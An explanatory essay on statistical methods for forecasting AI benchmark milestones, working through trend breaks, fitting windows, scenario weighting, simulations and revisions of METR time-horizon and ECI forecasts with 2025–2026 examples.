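The reasoning split had the smallest errors across the ECI, time horizons and mathematics. It showed a one-off jump with reasoning models, followed by a trend two to three times as steep. On any single measure, though, several of the accelerating curves did about as well. Epoch AI repeated the comparison with single data points or blocks of a tenth of the data removed, and kept a curve in the leading group if it beat the winner in at least 5% of these trials. The curves in the leading groups differed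 too much to give a precise growth rate.

On WeirdML, a single straight line with no acceleration did best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. The series also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone undetected. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, so companies can train models by trial and error. A milestone in a field without such checks may not follow the faster trend.

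The winning curve also benefits from hindsight. No reasoning model had come out when the ECI test began in June 2024, so no forecaster could have drawn a separate line for such models then. Epoch AI chose the two groups after seeing that they behaved differently. A forecaster who uses the reasoning line now assumes that no third kind of model will follow a different line.

### Finding a break and dating it

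A forecaster can also look for a break without deciding in advance which models belong together, by fitting a line that may bend once:

y = a + bt + c · max(0, t − τ).

The slope is b before the date τ and b + c after it. A computer tries many values of τ and keeps the one with the smallest sum of squared errors, or RSS. The bent line can never fit worse than the straight one, because c can be zero, so the comparison needs a penalty for the extra parameters. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion,

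BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln(n),

where n is the number of data points and k is the number of fitted parameters. Lower is better. The bend adds two parameters, its size and its date. With 13 points they cost 2 ln 13 = 5.1, and the bent line wins only if it cuts the squared error by about a third.

For the 13 reasoning-model records, the best-fitting bend is in late October 2025, when the slope rises from 12.6 to 17.3 points a year, a speed-up of 1.4 times. The bend reduces the squared error by 29%, from 14.7 to 10.4, but the straight line still has a slightly better BIC because the BIC penalises the bent line's extra parameters. Using the bent line would move the crossing of 170 from early January 2027 to early November 2026. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026 with a score of 166, was not used in the fit, so it provided a first check on both lines. The straight line predicted 165 to 166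 for that month and the bent line 167 to 168, so the new score favoured the straight line, though by less than the uncertainty in a single ECI score.

The forecaster can weight both lines by their odds instead of picking one. Raising e to half the difference in BIC gives the approximate odds between two models, here about 1.4 to 1 in favour of the straight line. A forecaster who beforehand put the odds at 4 to 1 against a break would multiply the two odds and get between 5 and 6 to 1 against. This approximation works best with many data points, so with 13 it is only a rough guide.

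The older break, in 2024, is much clearer, but its date is uncertain. Besides the April 2024 break in the ECI, Epoch AI found one in time horizons in October 2024, with growth 40% faster afterwards. It linked both breaks to the rise of reasoning models. The first reasoning model, o1-preview, came out in September 2024, five months after the ECI break, so either the April date is wrong or something else had already sped up progress.

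An analysis posted on the forum LessWrong tested how precisely METR's data date the change of pace. It dropped a random fifth of the record-setting models a few thousand times and refitted the bent line each time. In half of the fits, the break fell between late February and early May 2024, and the median was late April. In one in twenty, it fell at the start of 2023 or earlier, and in hardly any did it fall after mid-May 2024. Epoch AI's October date for the same measure lies well outside this range. This method measures how much the date depends on individual models, but not how much it depends on choices shared by every run, such as the version of the data and the rule for which models count.

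Uncertainty about the date of a break matters most when the break is recent, because the new slope is then fitted to only a few points and the date determines which ones. Anthropic fitted a bent line to its own variant of the ECI in spring 2026. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.9 times. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.3 times. The second estimate depended almost entirely on Claude Mythos Preview, which came two months after Opus 4.6 and scored about eight points higher. Claude Opus 4.7 then scored only one point above the old trend.

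A single high score can come from a one-time jump, after which the old pace resumes, or from a faster pace. If a trend of 14 points a year becomes 1.9 times as fast, it gains about one extra point a month. That extra gain is smaller than the usual scatter of 1.2 points after one month and well above it after three, but a one-time jump of three points would look the same by then. Telling the two apart takes several more record scores, which have arrived about every 53 days.

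### The evidence of another speed-up in 2026

In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), based on the slopes on Anthropic's variant of the ECI. METR's overall judgement, which also drew on interviews and internal data, was that the pace had about doubled, but thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's remark that 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other choices of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate using models from all developers was 1.4 times.

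That lower figure is more relevant to a question about the best model from any company. It also matches the 1.4 from the bent line through the 13 public records, although the two use different indices. METR suggested that the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

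According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the unreleased models behind the estimate include three whose training ended between July and October 2026. With public models alone, as thezvi notes, a forecaster could still argue that capability jumped once at Mythos and the pace did not change. The unreleased models make that argument hard to maintain. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart in several ways and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. If so, part of the 1.9 is a one-time gain, and the lasting speed-up is smaller.

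Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's team had some disagreements.

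METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, while other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. The cause matters for the forecast because AI's help should continue and may grow as models improve, whereas a delayed improvement in training methods stops speeding up progress once a company has adopted it.

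A second line of evidence came in November, when OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models. The loss, or log-perplexity, measures how poorly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce major mathematical results. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend, leaving out an unreleased model. In their fit, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old pace and about one at the new pace.

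A forecaster cannot apply that factor to a capability score. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904 and o3 has 0.902, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's variant of the ECI. These figures come from a reply to OpenAI by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and is rewarded for success, raises capability without lowering the loss, so capabilities rose quickly in 2024 and 2025 while the loss barely changed.

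The reverse seems to have happened in 2026. The four ECI records from February to June lie at most 2.7 points above the line fitted to the earlier records, although the loss was falling much faster. On 5 December, METR proposed a hypothesis to explain this, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). It is that models differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer chains of reasoning, so a model with a much lower loss may gain less from thinking for longer.

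### Why the speed-up might be temporary or an artefact

The most direct challenge to the 1.9 comes from nostalgebraist, who argues in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that each company's pace roughly doubled once. OpenAI's did in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and because OpenAI then led the field, the industry's trend sped up too. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but sped up in late 2025. On this account, the industry frontier has not doubled its pace twice. If Anthropic's speed-up is the same gain from reinforcement learning arriving late, the frontier should continue at roughly its recent pace, and multiplying the 14-point trend by 1.9 would be a mistake.

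This account explains why the estimate falls to 1.4 when all developers are included. It is weaker at explaining the signs METR found in interviews and internal data that AI was speeding up research, though METR considered the staff's productivity estimates hard to interpret. Infobae reports METR's caveat that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal growth look like an acceleration.

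The gains from reinforcement learning may also slow. At first it used a small share of training compute, so companies could increase that share much faster than they could build data centres. Once it takes a large share, the compute it uses can grow only as fast as total compute. On this argument, the faster pace after 2024 is a catch-up phase, and time horizons should return to doubling about every seven months. By April 2026 there was no clear sign of this, as METR's uncertain measurement of 17 hours was still in line with the fastest of its trends.

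A similar explanation exists for OpenAI's loss curve. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using computing power that was already available. Loss would then fall steeply for some months and more slowly afterward. OpenAI similarly attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, though it says that AI has contributed to the design of the most recent models.

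Some of the text is unpredictable, so the loss also has a minimum, whose value nobody knows. As models approach it, the curve will flatten even if capability keeps improving at the same pace, so extending the 2026 slope will eventually give wrong forecasts. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi doubts the philosopher Toby Ord's suspicion that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, but notes that OpenAI's test set is small. OpenAI also changed how it cuts text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some progress in 2024 and made the later fall in loss look more sudden.

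For time horizons, the doubling time over several years is more reliable than any recent estimate. METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has an interval of 5 to 66 hours, and Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be a statistical artefact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to include failed human attempts and the uncertainty in human times. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. If METR's most skilled people worked on the hardest tasks, those tasks would look too short, which could distort the slope, but this possible bias remains untested.

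Even an accurate benchmark trend may describe only tasks that are easy to check. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI's data on real work inside the company. The length of task that models could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. This is evidence against reading the trend as progress on all work, but not against a forecast of when models will reach a benchmark score, since the score covers only the benchmark's own tasks.

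The ECI and time horizons both depend heavily on the kinds of task that companies train for, so a change in training can change the slope of both at once. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate measures would normally be. Although the 2024 break appears in both, it may still overstate how much progress sped up on other kinds of task.

### Long and short fitting windows

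If the pace has changed, old data give a wrong slope. A forecaster can drop the old data, but a line through fewer points is much noisier. For n evenly spaced records over a window of W years, with scatter s around the line, the standard error of the slope is about

s · √(12/n) / W.

Halving the window length W also halves the number of records n, which multiplies the error in the slope by 2.8. With a scatter of 1.2 points and a record every 53 days, the error is about 0.6 points a year for a two-year window, 1.6 for one year and 4.5 for six months.

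Suppose the pace rose from 14 to 21 points a year one year ago. A line fitted to the last two years of data gives 17.5 points a year, 3.5 too low, so a line fitted to only the last year is better despite its noise. If the pace rose only to 15.4, the two-year line is off by 0.7 and is more accurate than the one-year line. Short windows are worthwhile only after large changes, and a forecaster rarely knows in advance whether the change was large.

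The reasoning-model records show how unstable a line fitted to a short window can be. For each of two dates, the table shows one line fitted to the last four records and another fitted to all the records available. The scores are those Epoch AI published in September 2026, which differ slightly from what a forecaster would have seen at the time.

| Date of the fit | Records used | Slope (points a year) | Error over the next six months | Forecast date for 170 |
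| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 October 2025 | Last 4 | 7.7 | 3.4 points | April 2028 |
| 7 October 2025 | All 7 | 12.7 | 1.1 points | March 2027 |
| 11 December 2025 | Last 4 | 14.4 | 1.4 points | January 2027 |
| 11 December 2025 | All 9 | 13.1 | 1.8 points | February 2027 |

Two new records moved the short-window forecast by 15 months and the long-window forecast by one month. The short window did slightly better in December, when the pace may have been rising, but in October it would have led a forecaster to announce a slowdown that did not happen. A compromise is to give older records less weight, for example by halving the weight for each year of age, so that the fit gradually adjusts to a real change.

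### Averaging over possible futures

Because no window of data can show whether the current pace will continue, a forecaster can describe several possible futures, give each a probability, and compute the chance of crossing the threshold in each.

Suppose the frontier score is 166 on 1 October 2026 and the threshold is 180, which is 14 points away. There is a 60% chance that the pace since 2024, 14 points a year, continues, a 20% chance that it falls to 7, roughly the rate before 2024, and a 20% chance that it rises to 21. For simplicity, any change happens immediately, and the score on a given date varies around the trend line with a standard deviation of 3 points.

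| Chance of reaching 180 by | Pace lasts (60%) | Pace reverts (20%) | Pace breaks again (20%) | Weighted average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 June 2027 | 12% | under 1% | 72% | 22% |
| 31 December 2027 | 88% | 4% | almost 100% | 73% |
| 31 December 2028 | almost 100% | 72% | almost 100% | 94% |

For the end of 2027, the average is 0.6 × 88 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 100, or about 73%. The forecaster must average the probabilities, not the paces, because the average pace of 14 points a year would give 88% again, the same as if the other two futures were impossible. The median date stays around the start of October 2027, but both tails grow. An early crossing becomes almost twice as likely, and the chance that the milestone has not been reached by the end of 2027 rises from 12% to 27%.

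The weights are a judgement, but the rate of past breaks is a starting point. The ECI goes back to 2022 and shows one clear break in about four and a half years, or two if the possible bend of October 2025 counts. If breaks arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next 15 months is about 24% with one past break and 43% with two. The 40% in the example is near the upper end of that range.

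The probabilities given to a slower and a faster pace depend on the evidence about causes. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic over the following 12 months, which favours the faster pace, but it was not confident, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the review. The catch-up explanations favour the slower pace. A forecaster who finds the two sets of arguments about equally convincing can leave each pace at 20%, while one who trusts METR's account of AI speeding up research might give the slower pace 10% and the faster one 30%. Moving from equal weights to 10% and 30% raises the chance of reaching the milestone by June 2027 from 22% to 29%, and by the end of 2027 from 73% to 83%.

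## Revising a forecast part-way through the year

A forecast made in January can't use any of that year's results. By October, most of the year's models have been released, and the forecaster can make a new forecast for the remaining months instead of adjusting the old one by intuition.

### Simulating the remaining months

On 1 October 2026 the best ECI score was 166, and the example milestone is 170 by 31 December. A simulation of the 92 days in between repeats these steps many times:

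1. Start from the frontier, 166, and from the height of the trend line, which is 166.4 on that day.
2. Draw a growth rate. With the weights used for the three paces above, that is 14 points a year in 60% of runs, 7 in 20% and 21 in 20%.
3. Draw the releases still to come. Four models near the frontier came out in the four months after Claude Fable 5, so each run scatters release dates at random, at an average of one a month. Some runs get no release and a few get six.
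4. Draw a score for each release. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored about two points below a line fitted to record-setters, so the example centres scores one point below the line, with a standard deviation of two points.
5. Keep the highest of 166 and the drawn scores.
6. Count the runs in which that maximum is at least 170.

About 276 runs in 1,000 pass the threshold, a chance of 28%.

| Pace (points a year) | Share of runs | Crossed by 31 October | Crossed by 30 November | Crossed by 31 December |
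| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 20% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 14 | 60% | 2% | 10% | 26% |
| 21 | 20% | 3% | 19% | 48% |
| All runs | 100% | 2% | 11% | 28% |

When releases come at random times, a forecaster can check the program by hand. If Λ is the expected number of releases that score 170 or more, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−Λ). At 14 points a year, a run has an average of three releases, and an average of 0.31 releases per run score 170 or more, so the chance is 1 − e^(−0.31), or about 26%.

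Over so short a period, the release rate and the typical score matter as much as the pace. Assuming two releases a month instead of one would raise the forecast from 28% to 46%, and so would centring the scores on the line instead of one point below it. A fuller version would also sample the line's height from Epoch AI's 500 versions of the index.

### What a month without a crossing changes

If October ends without a score of 170, the forecaster throws out the 24 runs in which a model crossed that month and recounts the rest. With F(t) for the chance, as seen on 1 October, that the crossing happens by date t, the revised chance for a deadline D is

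P(T ≤ D | T > t) = (F(D) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)).

If no model has crossed by the end of October, the chance of a crossing by year-end is 26%, and if none has by the end of November, it is (0.276 − 0.106) / (1 − 0.106), or 19%. Reducing the original 28% in proportion to the time elapsed would give 9% at the end of November. That is too low because the trend keeps rising, so a December release has a much better chance than an October one. Nearly all of the remaining probability is on 2027, since even at the slowest pace the models would almost certainly pass 170 by the end of that year.

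Two months without a crossing barely change the estimate of the pace. The share of runs at 21 points a year drops from 20% to 18%, and the share at 7 rises from 20% to 21%. The forecaster learns more from which strong models were released in those months and how they scored. If none were released, the weights on the three paces stay the same and the chance of a crossing in December is about 20%. If two were released, at the end of October and the end of November, and both scored 166, the weight on the fast pace falls from 20% to 9% and the weight on the slow pace rises to 30%. The chance for December falls only to 16%, but forecasts for later milestones change more because they depend more on the pace.

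If release dates are drawn at a constant random rate, a quiet month does not make the next release more likely. This is unrealistic because companies work to schedules. If two leading companies have gone three months without a major model, the forecaster may want to draw their next release dates from their usual gaps between releases, so that a quiet autumn raises the chance of a December release.

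### Scores that arrive late

The delay between a model's release and the publication of its METR score varies. According to the update log on METR's results page, the score for GPT-5.3-Codex appeared 15 days after the model's release, the score for Claude Opus 4.5 after 25 days and the score for Gemini 3 Pro after 77 days.

If a question resolves by publication date, the simulation also needs to draw a publication delay for each release and count only the models whose scores are published before the deadline. With a fixed delay of three weeks, no model released after 10 December can count, and the chance in the ECI example drops from 28% to 14%. The delay also weakens the evidence from a month with no score of 170. If the page still shows none on 30 November, that rules out a crossing only for models released before about 9 November.

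Some question writers allow extra time for the delay between a model's release and its measurement. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* (2025), a question on a play-money betting site, counts any model released by 31 August but stays open for two more months. A model released on the last day would still not be counted if its measurement took as long as Gemini 3 Pro's.

That question also shows how a new record changes a forecast. A record cannot fall, so a new one rules out low final values, just as a quiet month rules out early dates. In mid-December 2025, traders on Manifold gave a 16% chance that the best horizon would be below six hours. By 7 February 2026, after METR had published a figure of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and added several other models, they gave it 4%.

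### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, published forecasts for 2026 in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in mid-January. Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon METR would have reported by 31 December was 24 hours, and the 20th percentile was 15 hours. The 80th percentile was a horizon too long for METR to measure accurately, with a true value of probably around 40 hours. The longest published horizon at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5.

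The median is 2.3 doublings above 5 hours, and the 20th and 80th percentiles are each about 0.7 doublings from the median, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.84 doublings.

METR's own staff had made similar guesses a few weeks earlier. Nikola, a METR researcher, polled colleagues before the Claude Opus 4.5 figure came out, when the record was 2 hours 42 minutes. On average, 12 people gave a 68% chance that the end-2026 horizon would exceed 16 hours, and 10 people gave a 29% chance that it would exceed 32 hours. A bell curve over the number of doublings that fits both answers has a median of about 22 hours and a standard deviation of one doubling. That median implies three doublings in 13 months, or one every a little over four months, so the staff did not expect the seven-month trend to return.

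Those answers were conditional on METR still reporting a comparable figure at the end of the year, which the staff thought was only about 60% likely. The condition probably lowers the answers. METR is most likely to stop reporting a figure if models outgrow its tasks, so most of the futures that the poll leaves out have long horizons. If the horizon were above 16 hours in 90% of those futures, the overall chance of exceeding 16 hours would be 77% instead of 68%.

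Traders on Manifold held similar views. Around 1 February, prices there implied a 71% chance of more than 16 hours and a 23% chance of more than 32. This only weakly confirms the staff poll, because a trader had pasted the poll into the comments under the question.

### What one noisy measurement justifies

On 20 February, METR published an estimated time horizon of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5. On 3 March it corrected the estimate to about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In response, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that the January forecast already looked much too conservative, and guessed that the year-end horizon on METR's kind of task would be over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

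Forecasters usually combine a forecast with a noisy measurement by weighting each by its precision, so how far the forecast should move depends on the error in each. At the pace behind the January median, a 5-hour horizon in late November would grow to about 7 hours by early February. The measurement of 12 hours is log₂(12/7) = 0.78 doublings higher.

The interval from 5.3 to 66 hours is 3.6 doublings wide. A 95% interval spans about 3.9 standard deviations, so the standard error of the measurement is about 0.93 doublings. The forecaster must also judge how wrong the trend's 7 hours could be. Half a doubling is a reasonable assumption, because METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5, the starting point, implies an error of about that size. The weight on the new measurement is then

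w = 0.5² / (0.5² + 0.93²) = 0.22.

The forecaster moves 22% of the way, or 0.17 doublings. That raises the estimate for early February from 7 hours to 7.9 and the year-end median from 24 hours to about 27.

The weighting also makes the forecast less sensitive to measurement errors. Using the uncorrected 14.5 hours would have raised the forecast only from 27 hours to 28. Taking each figure at face value would have given a forecast of 50 hours in February and 41 in March. Even 41 hours is far short of 100, so a higher starting level cannot explain Cotra's revision by itself.

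The 27-hour figure is only approximate because the interval is lopsided. Its lower end is 1.2 doublings below 12 hours and its upper end is 2.5 doublings above. The trend's 7 hours is on the lower side, where the measurement is more precise than the average of the two sides suggests. Using the lower side alone gives an error of 0.6, a weight of 0.41 and a year-end median of about 30 hours. Raising the assumed error from half a doubling to a whole one would also increase the median, to 32 hours with the original, symmetric calculation.

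The interval also covers only some of the errors. In its March analysis, METR found that most reasonable changes to its method lower the horizons of recent models. Several applied to Claude Opus 4.6:

- Using only the private tasks, about 85% of the suite, cuts the estimate from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. The difference comes almost entirely from five published machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic said that it had not trained on them.
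- Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success cuts the estimate to 9 hours, although this credits the model with more successes. A few failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.
- Other reasonable curves lower the horizons of recent models by up to 35%.
- Errors in the human times probably inflate the longest tasks. Correcting for them might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

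With private tasks only, Claude Opus 4.6 is almost exactly on the January trend, and the surprise that prompted the revision disappears. METR thought the high scores on the published tasks were legitimate, so there is no reason to prefer the 7-hour estimate from private tasks over the 12-hour estimate from all tasks. A handful of tasks can move the estimate by that much. According to Understanding AI, METR's David Rein stressed that "extremely noisy" was meant literally.

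### The part of the revision that came from the pace

A forecaster working from early February needs a starting level and a doubling time. The table shows the horizon at the end of 2026 for three starting levels and for three doubling times that Cotra discusses.

| Doubling time | From 7 hours (trend) | From 7.9 hours (weighted) | From 12 hours (face value) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 212 days (2019 to 2025) | 21 hours | 23 hours | 35 hours |
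| 118 days (since 2024) | 48 hours | 55 hours | 83 hours |
| 3.5 months (2025 only) | 60 hours | 67 hours | 102 hours |

Cotra's figure of over 100 hours was a guess, not an extrapolation, but it matches the bottom right corner of the table, where the forecaster takes the new measurement at face value and assumes the fastest pace. The pace has the larger effect, since moving from the top row to the bottom nearly triples the horizon, while moving from the left column to the right multiplies it by 1.7.

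The February measurement was weak evidence about the pace. Starting from 5 hours in late November, a doubling time of 212 days predicts 6.4 hours for early February, and a doubling time of 3.5 months predicts 8 hours. Both are well below the measured 12 hours, by 0.9 and 0.6 doublings. The combined error of the two METR measurements is about 1.1 doublings, so the result favours the faster pace by only about 1.25 to 1. A forecaster who had given each pace a 50% probability would raise the faster one to 56%.

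Most of the evidence for the faster pace was already available in January, so much of the March revision corrected the January forecast using data from 2025. Cotra's footnotes show that horizons had doubled about every 3.5 months during 2025, which implied 54 hours by the end of 2026. The doubling time since 2024 implied 43 hours. Cotra instead used a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours, and raised it slightly. Cotra also lowered the forecast by mistakenly dating the 5-hour horizon to the start of January instead of 24 November, when Claude Opus 4.5 came out. Correcting the date adds about five weeks of growth, which raises the 43-hour estimate to about 53 hours.

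Cotra concluded that the previous year would have been a better guide than the previous seven. Extrapolating from the previous year worked on the ECI. The same set of January forecasts gave a median of 169, based on a top score of 154 and a recent pace of 15.5 points a year. GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 in September was in line with that forecast, since three more months at 14 points a year would bring the top score to about 169.5. But a single year of records gives a noisy slope, and a return to slower growth was still possible. The essay *METR Time Horizons* (2026) predicted such a return in 2026 or 2027.

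Other forecasters revised less. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut his median doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5, partly because of Claude Opus 4.6. Starting from a 5-hour horizon in January, these changes raise the year-end horizon from 23 hours to 40 for Kokotajlo and 32 for Lifland.

METR's next record, roughly 17 hours for a model from April 2026, came closer to Cotra's revised view than to the cautious one. At the January pace, the weighted 7.9 hours would have grown to about 10 by then, while 12 hours growing at the 2025 pace would have reached almost 18. If the April figure was about as noisy as the February one, it favours the 3.5-month doubling time over the 212-day one by about 1.6 to 1, counted from November. This is weak evidence, but it supports the same conclusion as the February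 result. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* applied a similar rule, treating one model above the trend as a small update and a second in a row as a larger one.

### What else moved Cotra

Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally and gave other reasons for the revision. METR estimated that 19 software tasks in its suite would take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four in all six runs, so Cotra found it implausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress.

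This evidence overlaps with the 12-hour figure because both come from the same runs, so a forecaster who updates on the horizon and then on the 14 tasks counts some of the same successes twice. Solving a task at least once is also a weak standard. If the ten tasks with mixed results had one success each, the model's average success rate on the 19 was 30%, and with five successes each it was 65%. A 12-hour horizon is consistent with that range. The count does support the long upper side of METR's interval, since the suite had few tasks that the model always failed. The lengths of most of these tasks are also only estimates.

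Cotra also cited evidence from outside METR's suite. AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler and had ported a large game, work that would take people weeks or months. Such projects have unusually exact specifications, which makes them easier for AI than METR's tasks, and Cotra thought agents already had horizons of more than 100 hours on projects of this kind. The Redwood Research essay went further, predicting horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. These examples are independent of METR's runs, but they involve a different class of task from the one in the January forecast.

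The time horizon, measured in the time one person would need, could grow faster than exponentially if long projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks. Programmers cannot share the work of debugging one failing test, because each step depends on the one before. An eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, splits a little. A month-long project splits fairly well between people, and projects that take several years of work nearly always do. If long projects do divide this way, an AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents planning and others carrying out the pieces.

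Cotra doubted that splitting long projects into short pieces would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. It is also unclear how much the argument should change a forecast of METR's time horizon. METR builds its tasks so that they do not split easily, and it treats 1,000 separate one-hour problems as one-hour work done 1,000 times. By that standard, an AI that completes a year-long project by dividing it into week-long pieces has shown a horizon of about a week. The argument is a better reason to expect AI to complete large real-world projects soon than to expect a particular METR score, though it makes the high end of the forecast more likely.

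In August, Planned Obsolescence (2026) checked Cotra's other January predictions, which covered ten tasks. Cotra had given AI an 80% chance of completing each of five tasks by the end of the year and a 20% chance for each of the other five, which implies about five successes. By 13 August, AI had clearly completed two of the easier tasks, playing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably completed a third, making a simple visual novel. Cotra also thought AI had met the spirit of the hard mathematics prediction, which was to produce a publishable research paper. Three or four successes after 60% of the forecast period is consistent with Cotra's estimate that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted, but whether AI was ahead of schedule or on schedule depends on a single disputed task.

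Cotra did not automatically raise the probabilities of more extreme events, such as the full automation of AI research, which was at 10% in January. One reason was that the ten tasks were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

### A question that is half answered by mid-year

Some questions depend on an average over the year instead of its last value, so part of the answer is fixed before the year ends. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* copies a question from a survey that closed on 25 January and is described in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. To resolve it, the organisers take every model that set a record in the 12 months up to the latest record-setter's release, fit a straight line to the logarithms of their horizons, and convert the slope into a doubling time. One trader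 calculated that if METR published no more measurements after Claude Opus 4.6, the answer would be 3.7 months, based on seven record-setting models.

By the middle of the year, roughly half of the points that will determine the final trend line exist. If records are evenly spaced and the pace changes once, at the midpoint, the fitted slope is the average of the two paces. Suppose horizons double every 3.7 months in the first half, which is 0.27 doublings a month. If the second half returned to the old seven-month trend, or 0.14 doublings a month, the average would be 0.21 and the fitted doubling time would be about 4.8 months. For the fitted doubling time to exceed five months, horizons would have to take longer than 7.7 months to double in the second half. Shortly after the Claude Opus 4.6 result, traders put the chance of a final figure of five months or more at 21%. A forecaster who saw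 a first half like this one should cut that probability sharply by July.

Scores from earlier in the year can still change if METR revises them. METR's January update of its task suite raised the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 from 4 hours 49 minutes to about 5 hours 20 minutes. A higher starting point makes the later rise look slower, so the same models give a longer doubling time. The question's rules also call for switching to a new task suite if METR publishes a clear successor of comparable difficulty. After the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, the organisers have to decide whether the new tasks are comparable before they can fit the final line.

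## The probability of a new record, and of who will hold it

A new record is much more likely than a distant milestone. The simulation of the remaining months of 2026 gave a 28% chance of an ECI score of 170 or more by 31 December. With the same settings, it gave about an 87% chance that a new model would score above 166, the best score on 1 October. Because the trend keeps rising, a strong but unexceptional model is enough to set a record after a month or two. The record had fallen by 17 November, when Epoch AI's *Our latest work* had two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, at the top of the index.

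### Records when nothing improves

Suppose that AI models did not improve and that each release scored at random around the same level. The nth release would then set a record with probability 1/n, because each of the first n releases is equally likely to be the best of them. Krug notes in *Records in a changing world* that this holds whatever the distribution of the scores. The expected number of records in n releases is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n, which is about ln n + 0.58.

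Counting records therefore tests for a trend without requiring us to know how the scores are distributed. Epoch AI's September data include 122 models, from o1-mini, released on 12 September 2024, to Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. These models set 13 records. With no trend, 122 releases would set 5.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.9.

Without a trend, the timing of the next record is also nearly impossible to predict. If the latest record came at release 20, the chance that it still stands at release N is 20/N. It has an even chance of being broken by release 40, but the average wait for the next record is infinite because very long waits are too likely.

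### Records when competitors improve

Records can keep coming at a steady rate if more competitors take part each time. Yang built a model of this kind, described by Krug, to explain Olympic records. If the number of competitors grows by a factor a from one event to the next, the chance of a record settles at (a − 1)/a. Yang put the growth at about 8% per Olympiad, which gives a chance of only 7%, too low to explain how often Olympic records fell. A growing number of models does not explain the ECI records either, because each half of the period from o1-mini to Fable 5 had 61 releases.

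Ballerini and Resnick instead assumed that the competitors themselves improve steadily. In their model the nth result is

X_n = Y_n + cn,

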